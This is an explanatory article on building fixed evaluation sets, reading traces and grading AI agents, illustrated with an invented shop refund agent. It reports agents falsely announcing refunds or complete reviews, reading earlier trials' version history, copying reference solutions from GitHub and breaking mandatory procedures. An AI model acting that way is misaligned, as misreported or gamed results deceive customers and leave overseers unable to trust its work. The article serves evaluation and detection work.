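# Fixed evaluation sets, execution traces and failure classes for AI agents

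## What an agent evaluation consists of and what one reported failure shows

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. Companies use agents to write software, operate office programs and answer customers. A customer-service agent may issue refunds or change bookings without a person approving each one. To evaluate an agent, a team gives it tasks with written criteria for success and counts how often it meets them. Ordinary software testing is not well suited to agents because, according to OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a model can produce different output from the same input.

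### The parts of an evaluation

An invented run by a shop's customer-support agent illustrates the basic vocabulary. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The agent calls a lookup tool with the customer's email address, and the tool returns two orders, one for the kettle and one for a toaster. The agent then calls the refund tool with the toaster's order number. The tool confirms the refund, and the agent tells the customer that the money for the kettle is on its way.

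The language model chose the words and the tool calls. The software around it is the harness: the prompt containing the shop's refund policy, the two tools, the memory of the conversation, the control flow that decides when the run ends, and any check that a refund must clear before it goes through. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, define a coding agent in the same way, as a language model inside a harness, so a test result belongs to the pair. They cite an experiment by Lewis, who kept the model and 169 programming tasks fixed and changed only how the harness managed the model's context, the text it has before it at each step. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. (Some authors also speak of an "evaluation harness", meaning the separate software that runs the tests. Here the word always means the software around the model.)

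A task is one test case, with a fixed starting state (a database holding the two orders), an instruction (the customer's message) and criteria for success (a full refund on the kettle order and no other change). Each attempt by the agent at a task is a trial. A grader, which can be code, a model or a person, decides whether the trial passed. For the kettle task, a few lines of code comparing the refund records with the criteria would be enough. An evaluation set is a collection of tasks that the team keeps fixed so that two versions of the agent can be tested on the same tasks. The pass rate is the number of trials that passed divided by the number run. A report of the pass rate should include both numbers, because 70% of ten trials on two tasks is much weaker evidence than 70% of several hundred trials on a hundred tasks.

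The trace, also called the transcript or trajectory, is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call, tool result and change of state. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the example, the outcome is a refund on the toaster order and none on the kettle order, regardless of what the closing message said. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

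Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 published trials from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which code compares the final database with the correct one. In one failed trial, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that was not recorded in the database. Advani calls this kind of failure false success. It made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail parts of the benchmark, but only 3% in the telecom part. The simulated telecom customer could check the state of the system independently, which may explain the difference, but Advani leaves the cause open because only one domain worked this way. The labels came from pattern matching on the agents' closing messages, and human readers agreed with them on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

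Coding agents also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then checked the traces to see which files the agents had opened. A file counted as touched if one line unique to it appeared anywhere in the tool results. Even by this lenient test, 774 of 1,140 reviews were incomplete. In 409 of those, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed completeness missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. An agent's final message is therefore poor evidence of what it did, both for a developer trying it out and for a customer deciding whether to complain.

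### What a single complaint can establish

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle notices the toaster refund and writes to the shop. The complaint is only a claim until the team finds the trace and the refund record, which prove that this agent, with this harness, can refund the wrong order. A single confirmed case disproves any assurance that the failure cannot occur, and it gives the team something specific to look for. Aviation has long relied on such reports. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds a voluntary and confidential scheme through which pilots and controllers report incidents, and it uses the reports to find deficiencies in the national aviation system.

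We can't tell from the complaint how often the agent refunds the wrong order, because we would also need to know how many refunds it issues. One wrong refund in fifty is an emergency, but one in fifty thousand may be a lower error rate than human staff would have. The rate also depends on which total is used. Advani's 616 false successes are 36% of the failed trials in the whole collection but 6% of all trials.

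The shop also cannot estimate how often the agent fails by dividing complaints by conversations, because complaints are a selected sample of failures. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse and self-selected, skewed toward severe problems, and rarely accompanied by an explanation. False success makes the selection worse, because a customer who has just read that the money is on its way has no reason to write again until the bank statement arrives, and may not check it then. Publicity can have the opposite effect. If the kettle story spreads on social media, complaints about refunds may double even though the agent behaves as before. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that reports of side effects cannot establish how often a side effect occurs, partly because publicity and a product's time on the market influence how many people report.

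Even a perfect record of complaints would not remove the variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 trials in which coding agents were each run ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks graded by unit tests. With nothing changed between runs, each agent's lowest and highest pass rates on the full set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness from the model's choice of words, because rounding and the batching of requests on shared hardware still alter the computation. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small difference then grew into a different approach to the problem.

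Scores on single tasks vary much more from run to run than averages do. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that one of the agents, which passed 34.4% of its trials, would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. On about 37% of the tasks, five attempts would therefore include both passes and failures. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, includes an extreme case in which one agent attempted the same task three times from an identical starting state and its scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 out of 1.

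Some agents are more consistent across runs. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that three runs of a database benchmark gave the same result every time on 93% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 78 to 79% with two other models. These figures somewhat overstate consistency, because three runs give fewer chances for results to differ than five or ten would. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. Agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so.

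Because of this variation, a single complaint cannot show that a repair worked. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order in a fraction *p* of trials on the kettle task, and the team adds a line to the prompt that has no effect. If trials are independent, the chance that *n* reruns are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.2, a single rerun is clean 80% of the time, and five reruns are all clean 33% of the time. The team would need 14 clean reruns before the chance of getting that result from a useless change fell below 5%. A patch that cut the failure rate from 20% to 5% could also look useless if the team reran the task once and happened to get one of the remaining failures.

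Those reruns would also test only one task. A new instruction to ask for the order number before every refund might fix the kettle case but leave the agent unable to help customers who have lost their confirmation email. A task that an earlier version passed and a later version fails is a regression, and repeating the original task any number of times won't reveal regressions in other tasks.

### "It worked when I tried it"

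Favourable anecdotes have the same defects, though people tend to question them less. OpenAI lists "it seems like it's working" among the practices to avoid in evaluation. One successful trial proves that the agent can do the task, but an agent that fails one time in four will still pass three trials in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³), so a short demonstration without failures is weak evidence that customers will have the same experience. The person trying the agent has also usually chosen the task and knows how to phrase requests the agent will understand.

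Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how misleading a single run can be. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each finished program was tested on a million flights that no agent had seen, and its score was the chance that it rated a late flight as more likely to be delayed than a punctual one. They ran three agents 52 times each on a smaller model and again on a larger one. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference more than seven times its standard error. But when one run on each model was compared, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

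The highest-scoring runs deserve particular suspicion, and anyone presenting their results should first read the code behind them. In one part of the study, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

### From the complaint to a measured rate

Anthropic's guide describes how teams without an evaluation set handle complaints. They wait for a complaint, reproduce the problem by hand, fix it, and hope that nothing else has broken, then repeat this for the next one. This routine usually breaks down when users report that the agent feels worse after an update and the team has no way to check. The team chooses what to work on from a selected report, then relies on one manual trial to judge whether the problem is real and another to judge whether it is gone. The account is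 based on Anthropic's own work and its customers', and the guide doesn't count how many teams work this way. According to the guide, manual testing and intuition get a team surprisingly far at the start, but the trouble grows once the agent is in use at scale.

The invented shop takes the other course. The error its customer complained about is realistic. When Rabanser and colleagues checked traces from a customer-service benchmark for four kinds of violation, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common. The shop's team builds 100 tasks, drawing on failures it has seen, and runs the agent 5 times on each. Of the 500 trials, 350 pass, which gives an estimated pass rate of 70%, with a margin of error. The team has a trace for each of the 150 failed trials but does not yet know how many involve a refund on the wrong order.

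The 70% pass rate also doesn't show how the failures are spread across tasks. The agent might pass 70 tasks every time and fail the other 30 every time, or it might pass half the tasks three times out of five and the other half four times out of five. Both patterns give 350 passes. In the first case, the shop has a list of requests its agent cannot handle, while in the second, any request may occasionally fail. The team can tell these cases apart because it ran each task five times rather than once.

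The team next writes the tasks and holds them fixed, grades every trial by its outcome, and computes the pass rate. It reads the traces of the failed trials to find the step where each went wrong, then sorts the failures into classes, which are named groups of failures that share a describable mistake, and counts them. It repairs one class, usually by changing the harness, and retests on the same tasks and on others that nobody consulted during the repair. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend reading traces sooner. They start from representative runs, write notes on what went wrong, group the notes into categories and count them, and use the result to decide which evaluations to write. In practice the two orders overlap, since the shop already had one trace, the toaster refund, before it wrote its first task.

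## Building the task set from real failures and holding it fixed

The shop's first task comes from the trace of the toaster refund. The complaint can't be used as a test case on its own, because the customer wrote it for a person who could look up the order and ask questions. Benchmarks built from real work have the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. The benchmark's public part has 731 software tasks taken from the history of code repositories. Developers had written the original bug reports and tests while collaborating, often over long discussions, so these did not always form self-contained tasks.

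### From the complaint to a test case

The team first restores the customer's records as they stood before the agent acted. Today's database would be wrong because it already contains the toaster refund. The team also needs the date of the conversation, and the refund policy and tools in use that day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends also keeping the evidence that led the organisation to accept the finished work. For the shop, this might be the correction a human colleague made after the complaint. Jarmak also warns that real prompts can contain customer data, and that redaction may remove whatever made the task difficult. The shop can safely replace the customer's name, but deleting the toaster order would remove what the task is meant to test.

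Next, the team runs the agent several times from the recovered state to reproduce the failure. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests how well computer-using agents recover from errors, accepts a failure only if the agent fails all three runs from a clean start. This rule discards most intermittent failures. An agent that refunds the wrong order in 20% of trials would fail three runs in a row less than 1% of the time. The shop wants to measure intermittent failures too, so it keeps the task if one trace confirms the failure and uses the reruns to estimate roughly how often it occurs.

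The team then removes irrelevant details, such as the customer's mention of a late delivery or a discount code, one at a time. It reruns the agent after each removal, several times if the failure is intermittent, and has to stop before it removes something the agent needs. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on the making of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, describes task writers who start with a prompt that works and delete words until the agent fails. The resulting task is hard only because it withholds a fact. If the customer's message no longer mentioned the kettle, the agent could only guess which order to refund, unless it could ask someone.

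Finally, the team writes the success criteria. The kettle task requires a full refund and no other change, but does not specify a method. An agent that identifies the right order from the item names should pass, and so should one that asks the customer.

### Variants and cases where the agent should hold back

With only one task, a team could get the agent to pass by adding a line about kettles to its prompt, without fixing the underlying failure. The shop therefore writes variants in which the customer has two, three or five orders, the damaged item is a lamp, or the customer gives a name instead of an email address. In every variant, the agent must match the complaint to the right order.

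Variants also test the team's explanation of the failure. The team may believe the agent gets confused when a customer has several orders. But the toaster was second in the list the lookup tool returned, and the agent may refund whichever order comes last. Changing the number of orders would not distinguish between these explanations, so some variants should put the damaged item at the end of the list.

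First explanations often fail such tests. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain each failure and then build "sibling" tasks that kept the supposed trigger but changed the setting, the data or the output format. They ran the same agent on the siblings, and a model judged whether the same error recurred. For only 20 of the 119 explanations tested, the error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three siblings. It recurred in a smaller share for 26 explanations and in none for 48, and the other 25 had too few siblings to count. The 48 explanations are not necessarily wrong, because an intermittent error can be absent from a few siblings by chance. Still, a team that writes ten variants from its first guess may find that none of them provokes the failure.

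The set also needs cases in which the behaviour should not occur. Anthropic learned this when it built evaluations for web search in its Claude.ai chat product. Testing only questions that required a search could have led to a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from what it knows, such as who founded Apple. The team revised both the prompt and the evaluation many times to balance searching too rarely against searching too often.

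For the shop, the equivalent cases include a customer who asks how refunds work without wanting one, a customer who wants a replacement kettle, and a customer whose return period has ended. Without these cases, an agent that refunded every damaged item would score very well. The set should also include customers with a single order. For these customers, the team adds a criterion that the agent must not ask for information it already has, because a grader that checks only refunds might pass a repair that makes the agent ask for an order number every time.

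### Checking that a task is fair

Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a trial and could pass the task themselves. Suppose the agent refunds the price of the kettle but not the delivery charge. If one support manager would pass this and another would fail it, the team has to define "full refund" before it runs anything. Bercovich suggests a stricter test. If two experts each wrote a grader from the instruction alone, any solution that passed one grader should also pass the other.

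Benchmark builders apply these ideas by having people do the tasks. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer-use tasks, two annotators independently completed each task. The builders made revisions where the annotators disagreed and removed tasks that stayed ambiguous or infeasible. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a blind check in repairing SWE-Bench Pro. After one engineer edited an instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the edited text alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

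Each task should also have a reference solution, a known way to complete it that passes the grader. For the kettle task, a short script can look up the email address, find the order containing a kettle and refund it. The script must use only information the agent would have, because if its author typed in the order number, the script would pass even when the lookup tool returned nothing. The team should also check that an agent that does nothing fails.

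These two runs take little compute, but they miss many defects. Huang and colleagues used both in 1,451 rounds of automated task building, and 349 candidates failed them. A model then read the instruction and the grader for candidates that had passed both runs, and rejected another 638. In 255 rounds, the model found that the grader imposed a requirement the instruction did not state.

Unstated requirements are common in well-known benchmarks too. An audit of Terminal-Bench showed that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at a particular file path. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description does not include that name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Dan and colleagues repaired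 or discarded 141 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, mainly because of unstated requirements. Most of the repairs added a short statement of a requirement the tests already enforced.

The instruction can leave out information the agent can find elsewhere. The kettle customer doesn't have to state the refund policy, because it is in the agent's prompt. But if managers also expect a photograph of the damage before any refund, and that rule isn't in the prompt or available through a tool, the grader can't fairly require the agent to ask for one.

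### Tasks that no trial passes

Anthropic advises that when a capable model never passes a task in many trials, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified supports this. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Dan and colleagues found similar evidence when they followed 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 of which every earlier agent configuration had failed. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15.

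The rule is much weaker for tasks that have already passed careful checks. Huang and colleagues rejected candidate tasks whose reference solutions failed. When they later audited nine environments in which every tested agent had failed, the reference solution passed in all nine, so these tasks were solvable and the agents' failures were more likely to be real.

The shop runs five trials per task, and an agent that passes a task 20% of the time will fail all five about 33% of the time. If a task has no passes in five trials, its traces are worth reading, but a broken task would become the leading explanation only after many more failures. Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints to the instruction, including the method to use. If an agent still fails with that help, the grader is a likely cause. Many trials reaching the same wrong answer can also mean the task is flawed, since the agents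 may all have read the instruction in a reasonable way that its author didn't foresee.

### How many tasks to write

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early in development, a single change to the agent often has a large effect, which a small set is enough to detect. In a set of 40 tasks, a change that raises the pass rate from 50% to 80% adds 12 passes, but an improvement of two percentage points adds less than one. Mature agents therefore need larger and harder sets. Anthropic also advises against waiting to build the set, because the team would later have to work out its success criteria from a live system. Tasks from the bug tracker and the support queue also reflect what users do, and the team can start with the failures that hurt users most.

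Good tasks take a lot of work to create, which is another reason to start small. Bercovich says some Terminal-Bench tasks took their author and reviewer well over forty hours combined. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours each. LangChain's *How we build evals for Deep Agents* warns that adding hundreds of tests indiscriminately can create an illusion of progress, because a rising score may not reflect behaviour that matters in use. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tags each test by category and writes a note explaining what it measures.

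The shop should also record which incident each task came from, because twenty versions of the kettle complaint contain less information than twenty separate incidents, and a count of 100 tasks could hide the repetition. Larger sets are useful once an agent is in use. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes monitoring an agent with fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions, and recommends running the full benchmark periodically to check that a subset still gives a similar pass rate.

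### What the pass rate represents

The shop's 70% does not estimate how often real customers get a good result. The team chose many of its tasks because the agent had failed on similar requests, so difficult requests are overrepresented. Reweighting can correct the part of this distortion that comes from the mix of request types. Suppose the 100 tasks fall into two groups, or strata, and the team knows from its logs how often each kind of request occurs in real traffic. All the figures are invented.

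| Request type | Tasks | Trials | Passed | Pass rate | Share of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10% |
| Order status | 40 | 200 | 170 | 85% | 90% |
| Whole set | 100 | 500 | 350 | 70% | 100% |

The reweighted pass rate is the sum of *w* × *p* over the strata, where *w* is a stratum's share of real traffic and *p* is its pass rate. For the shop this gives 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 85% = 82.5%. The 40 order-status tasks now carry 90% of the weight, so an error in their pass rate greatly affects the total.

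Correcting for oversampling can change a result substantially. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that extend what an agent can do. The researchers oversampled packages with scripts, which made up 40% of the sample but 11.5% of the full collection. The raw share of vulnerable packages in the sample was 38.7%. Weighting for scripts and other features of the sample lowered it to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that the study's automated detector found in the full collection.

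Oversampling still makes sense when the important cases are rare. Jarmak describes a workload with 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defective ones. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Reweighting by request type cannot correct for how tasks were selected within each type. If the shop wrote its 60 refund tasks from complaints, they are probably harder than ordinary refund requests, which would make the 60% pass rate too low as an estimate for refunds in general. *proxymate* (2026), a method for checking whether labelled samples represent a wider population, recommends fallbacks for when weighting fails. A team can label more cases from the missing groups, narrow its claim to the cases the sample covers, report a range under different assumptions, or report only the segments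 it has sampled well. For the shop, the most useful remedy is to turn a random sample of ordinary refund conversations from its logs into tasks and keep them separate from those based on complaints. Until then, it should describe the 60% as the pass rate on refund requests like those that have caused trouble before.

### What has to stay fixed

Holding the set fixed means fixing the wording of the tasks and much else, including the simulated user that many of the shop's tasks need. The simulated user is a second language model that plays the customer and answers the agent's questions.

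| Held fixed | In the shop's set | What an unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Instructions and success criteria, under a version number | Make the test easier, so that the agent seems to have improved |
| Environment | Database snapshot, memory and time limits | Make a working agent crash or run out of time |
| Tools | Local copies of the lookup and refund tools | Break the agent by renaming a field |
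| Simulated user | The model playing the customer, and its prompt | Give away the order number before the agent asks |
| Clock | The date of the original conversation | Put a valid return outside the return period |
| Grader | Code, and any model that judges trials | Give the same trial a different verdict |
| Trial count | Five per task | Give each task more chances to pass at least once |

Even the memory available to the agent can change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same model and harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest one, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they also let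 agents succeed with approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages.

Live tools change in ways the team does not control. *DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating agents stage by stage, uses scenarios with local tools to avoid the outages, data format changes, delays and usage limits of outside services. But the shop's copies must behave like the real tools, or the team will be testing a different product. A fixed clock is easier to arrange. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of computer use across platforms, the simulated bank always treats 1 June 2026 as today, so an instruction containing "tomorrow" means the same thing in every run.

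In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how much the simulated user can affect an agent's score by keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changing only the model playing the customer. Across seven simulators, the average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 overall and from 0.588 to 0.886 on the retail tasks. Each simulator played each task once, so run-to-run variation accounts for some of the spread. The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which made the agent's job easier even when it had little effect on the score. In the kettle task, a simulated customer who opened with the order number would remove the difficulty.

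The effect is not always large. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, found only a small spread when it changed the model playing the customer. This simulator broke the rules of the interaction on 4 of 50 tasks with one prompt and on none with a more explicit one. Since a team can't know in advance how sensitive its own tasks are, it should fix both the simulator's model and its prompt. This makes comparisons fair, though the simulated customer may still be unrealistic.

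The agent is the only part the team means to change, and the team should record exactly which version it tested. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) attaches a "freeze record" to every reported run. The record identifies the model, prompt, environment and grader, and includes a hash of the task list, a short code that changes if anyone edits the list. When the team has to correct a task, it should give the set a new version number and rerun the old agent on it, because the pass rate on the old set is no longer a fair baseline.

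### Starting every trial clean

Each trial must begin from the same state. If the first trial refunds the kettle and the team doesn't reset the database, the second begins with the refund already in place. An agent that did nothing would then pass, while one that tried to issue the refund might get an error. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the version history left by previous trials. A shared problem can also make several trials fail. If one full disk causes five failures, they count as a single piece of evidence about the disk and reveal little about the agent.

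*OS-Omni* describes a proper reset. Before each task, a program restores the application's data to a fixed starting set, adds the records the task needs, opens the application and checks the starting state. The agent takes over only after this check. Without it, a failed reset would look like a failure by the agent.

Trials may also need isolation from the internet. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

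### Hard sets and regression sets

Anthropic distinguishes capability sets from regression sets. A capability set contains tasks the agent struggles with, so its pass rate should start low. A regression set contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. A team that mixed the two could miss a serious regression, because new passes on hard tasks would offset new failures on easy ones.

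The shop's 100 tasks, with a pass rate of 70%, are mainly a capability set. The shop can build a regression set from conversations that went well. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that retrains small language models using production failures, builds its regression sets from cases the model got right, spread across the types of case it handles. Each set is 30% to 100% as large as the corresponding set of failures.

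Tasks can also move from the capability set to the regression set once the agent passes them reliably. Five passes out of five are too few to justify the move. Twenty straight passes are stronger evidence, because an agent with an 80% chance of passing a task would achieve them only about 1% of the time. Whole benchmarks can move too. Frontier models' pass rate on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the best system solves 99.4% of the repaired version. Dan and colleagues now recommend it as a regression test for agent products, since a failure on a task that all recent systems solve is worth investigating.

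Occasional failures are normal even when the agent hasn't changed. If a regression set contains 50 tasks and the agent has a 99% chance of passing each one, about 39% of runs through the set will include at least one failure. The team should rerun the failed task several times and read the traces before blaming the latest version.

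## Grading runs and measuring the grader's own errors

The shop's pass rate is calculated from the grader's verdicts, so the grader's mistakes change it just as the agent's do. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) measured how common grading mistakes are in four families of benchmarks for tool-using agents. Three experts read the traces of 496 trials and decided whether each had succeeded. The official verdict differed from theirs in 92 trials, or 18.5%. Some wrong verdicts failed good work and others passed bad work. These errors partly cancel out in the total, so a plausible pass rate can hide many of them. The audit covered one agent per benchmark, and other agents might trigger the errors more or less often.

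### Three graders for one refund

To check whether the kettle customer got the right refund, code can compare the refund records with the task's criteria. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but someone has to decide which fields to compare. If the code compared every field with a stored copy of the correct database, it would fail a correct refund whose timestamp was different.

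The explanation the customer receives is harder to check with code. A language model can read the conversation and apply a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The shop's criteria might be that the agent named the right order, gave the amount the tool confirmed, and said when the money would arrive. Anthropic advises grading each criterion in a separate model call and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide. Model graders can be inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated the same setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark graded by a language model, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%.

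A support manager can judge cases that the rubric did not anticipate, such as a customer who agrees to keep the cracked kettle for half the price. But expert review is slow. The audit of 496 trials took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per trial. At that rate, reviewing 500 trials of each new version would take about 90 hours. It makes more sense for the managers to write the rubric, label a sample for checking the model grader, and decide disputed cases.

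The model grader should not be able to overrule a failed database check. Advani tested five language models as graders on customer-service trials, including many in which the agent had falsely claimed success. Each grader's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the graders, but removing them did not raise any score above 0.65. Advani also trained a simple word-frequency classifier on trials with known outcomes, and it scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after their audit, runs its database and file checks first and uses a model only for criteria that code can't check reliably.

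### When to grade the steps

Anthropic found it too rigid to fail every trial that departs from a prescribed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the task's author did not foresee. For example, a grader that required a call to the lookup tool would fail an agent that asked the kettle customer for the order number and then issued the right refund.

Some steps matter even when the outcome is correct. If the agent refunds the kettle without checking the customer's identity, the final database is correct when the customer is honest, but the same behaviour would let a stranger claim someone else's refund. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct final state reached by breaking a mandatory rule. According to Advani's summary of that work, 27 to 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, contained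 procedural violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that an automated checker found at least one violation in 48 of 58 tau2-bench traces with a perfect score. These shares are hard to interpret as risks, because they count a missed confirmation alongside more serious violations, and any false alarms by the checker would inflate them.

The shop can grade the identity check without prescribing the rest of the path. Its code checks whether the agent successfully verified the right customer's identity at any point before the refund call. The code should read the tool's result as well as the call, since an agent could run the check, get a failure and issue the refund anyway. The team should add a rule like this only where skipping the step would be wrong whatever the outcome, and the agent's prompt must state the rule too.

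### Grading errors that look like agent errors

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the grading and tasks were corrected and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

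*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark rose from 42% to 95%. Most of the increase came from replacing the maintainers' harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which raised the score to 78%. The maintainers then checked the agent's answers by hand, marked as correct eight tasks that the grader had failed, and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%. Opus 4.1 did worse with the new harness, scoring 42% with Claude Code and 51% with the maintainers' harness.

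The maintainers had tried to allow for rounding by running each paper's code three times and accepting any answer within a range calculated from the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader failed answers that differed only in their last decimal places. Few people noticed while the best agents scored about 20%, because most failures were real. As agents improve, grading errors make up a growing share of failures.

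Manual regrading can introduce bias. A review limited to failed trials can raise a score but not lower it, and reviewing only one agent's trials gives that agent an advantage. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so the 95% score is not comparable with those below it. The shop should apply a corrected grader to the old agent's trials too, as with a corrected task, and check a sample of passes as well as the failures.

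The stored reference answer can also be wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that 360 of 945 automatically generated tasks had a reference answer that contradicted the request the agent saw. In some cases, the program that wrote the tasks had picked a product for the request and then picked again at random for the answer, so an agent that did as it was asked would have failed. Anthropic describes a similar problem in a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR. Some tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that ignored the instruction did better than models that followed it.

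Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) looked for such faults systematically while building the document-editing benchmark in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. In each of its 2,125 tasks, a model edits a document and then reverses the edit. A program parses the result and compares it with the original. The researchers ran every task five times with each of two models and flagged the tasks on which both models scored below 80%. A language model then sorted the flagged tasks by cause. The last column gives invented equivalents from the shop.

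| Cause | Meaning | Remedy | Equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser error | The edit was right, but the program did not recognise it | Correct the program | The grader expects "49.00" and the refund record contains "49" |
| Prompt error | Even a perfect model could not have reversed the edit | Rewrite or delete the task | The customer has two kettle orders and the task gives no way to tell which is meant |
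| Model error | The instructions were clear and the model failed | None needed, since the failure is real | The agent refunds the toaster |

After each round of corrections, the researchers ran the tests again. Making a parser more tolerant can let real errors through, so they also tested each scoring program on deliberately damaged documents. A document with a quarter of its sections deleted, for example, should score no higher than 75%. The shop can similarly keep the trace and refund records from the original toaster complaint and check that every new version of the grader still fails them.

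### Passes the agent did not earn

Graders that are too lenient are harder to notice, because teams have less reason to investigate a pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In one airline task, the customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Doing nothing also leaves it unchanged, and the grader did not check what the agent told the customer.

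The shop's task about an expired return period has the same weakness. The team can fix it by requiring the agent to look up the order and tell the customer why it can't give a refund. But searching the reply for a particular word or number is a weak test. If the grader only checks for the correct refund amount, an agent that lists the price of every order will pass.

A capable agent may find such gaps without help, as Claude did when it read the version history left by earlier trials. If the shop's agent could write directly to the refund table, it could create the expected record without paying anyone. The grader should read records that only the refund tool can change, and the agent should have no access to the grader's files. Before trusting a grader, the team can test it on deliberately bad agents, including one that refunds every order and one that replies with everything in the customer's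 account.

Some unexpected solutions are legitimate. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in tau2-bench where Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and failed the task because of it. Whether this should pass depends on what the airline wants its policy to allow, so the task's author has to decide that and write it into the criteria.

### Calibrating a model grader

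Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent mixes up a customer's orders. The database check can't count every case. If the agent reads the toaster's purchase date and wrongly refuses to refund the kettle, the database shows no refund, just as it would if the agent had failed to find the customer's account. The team therefore has a language model read each trace and flag "wrong order" if the agent acted on an order other than the one the customer meant.

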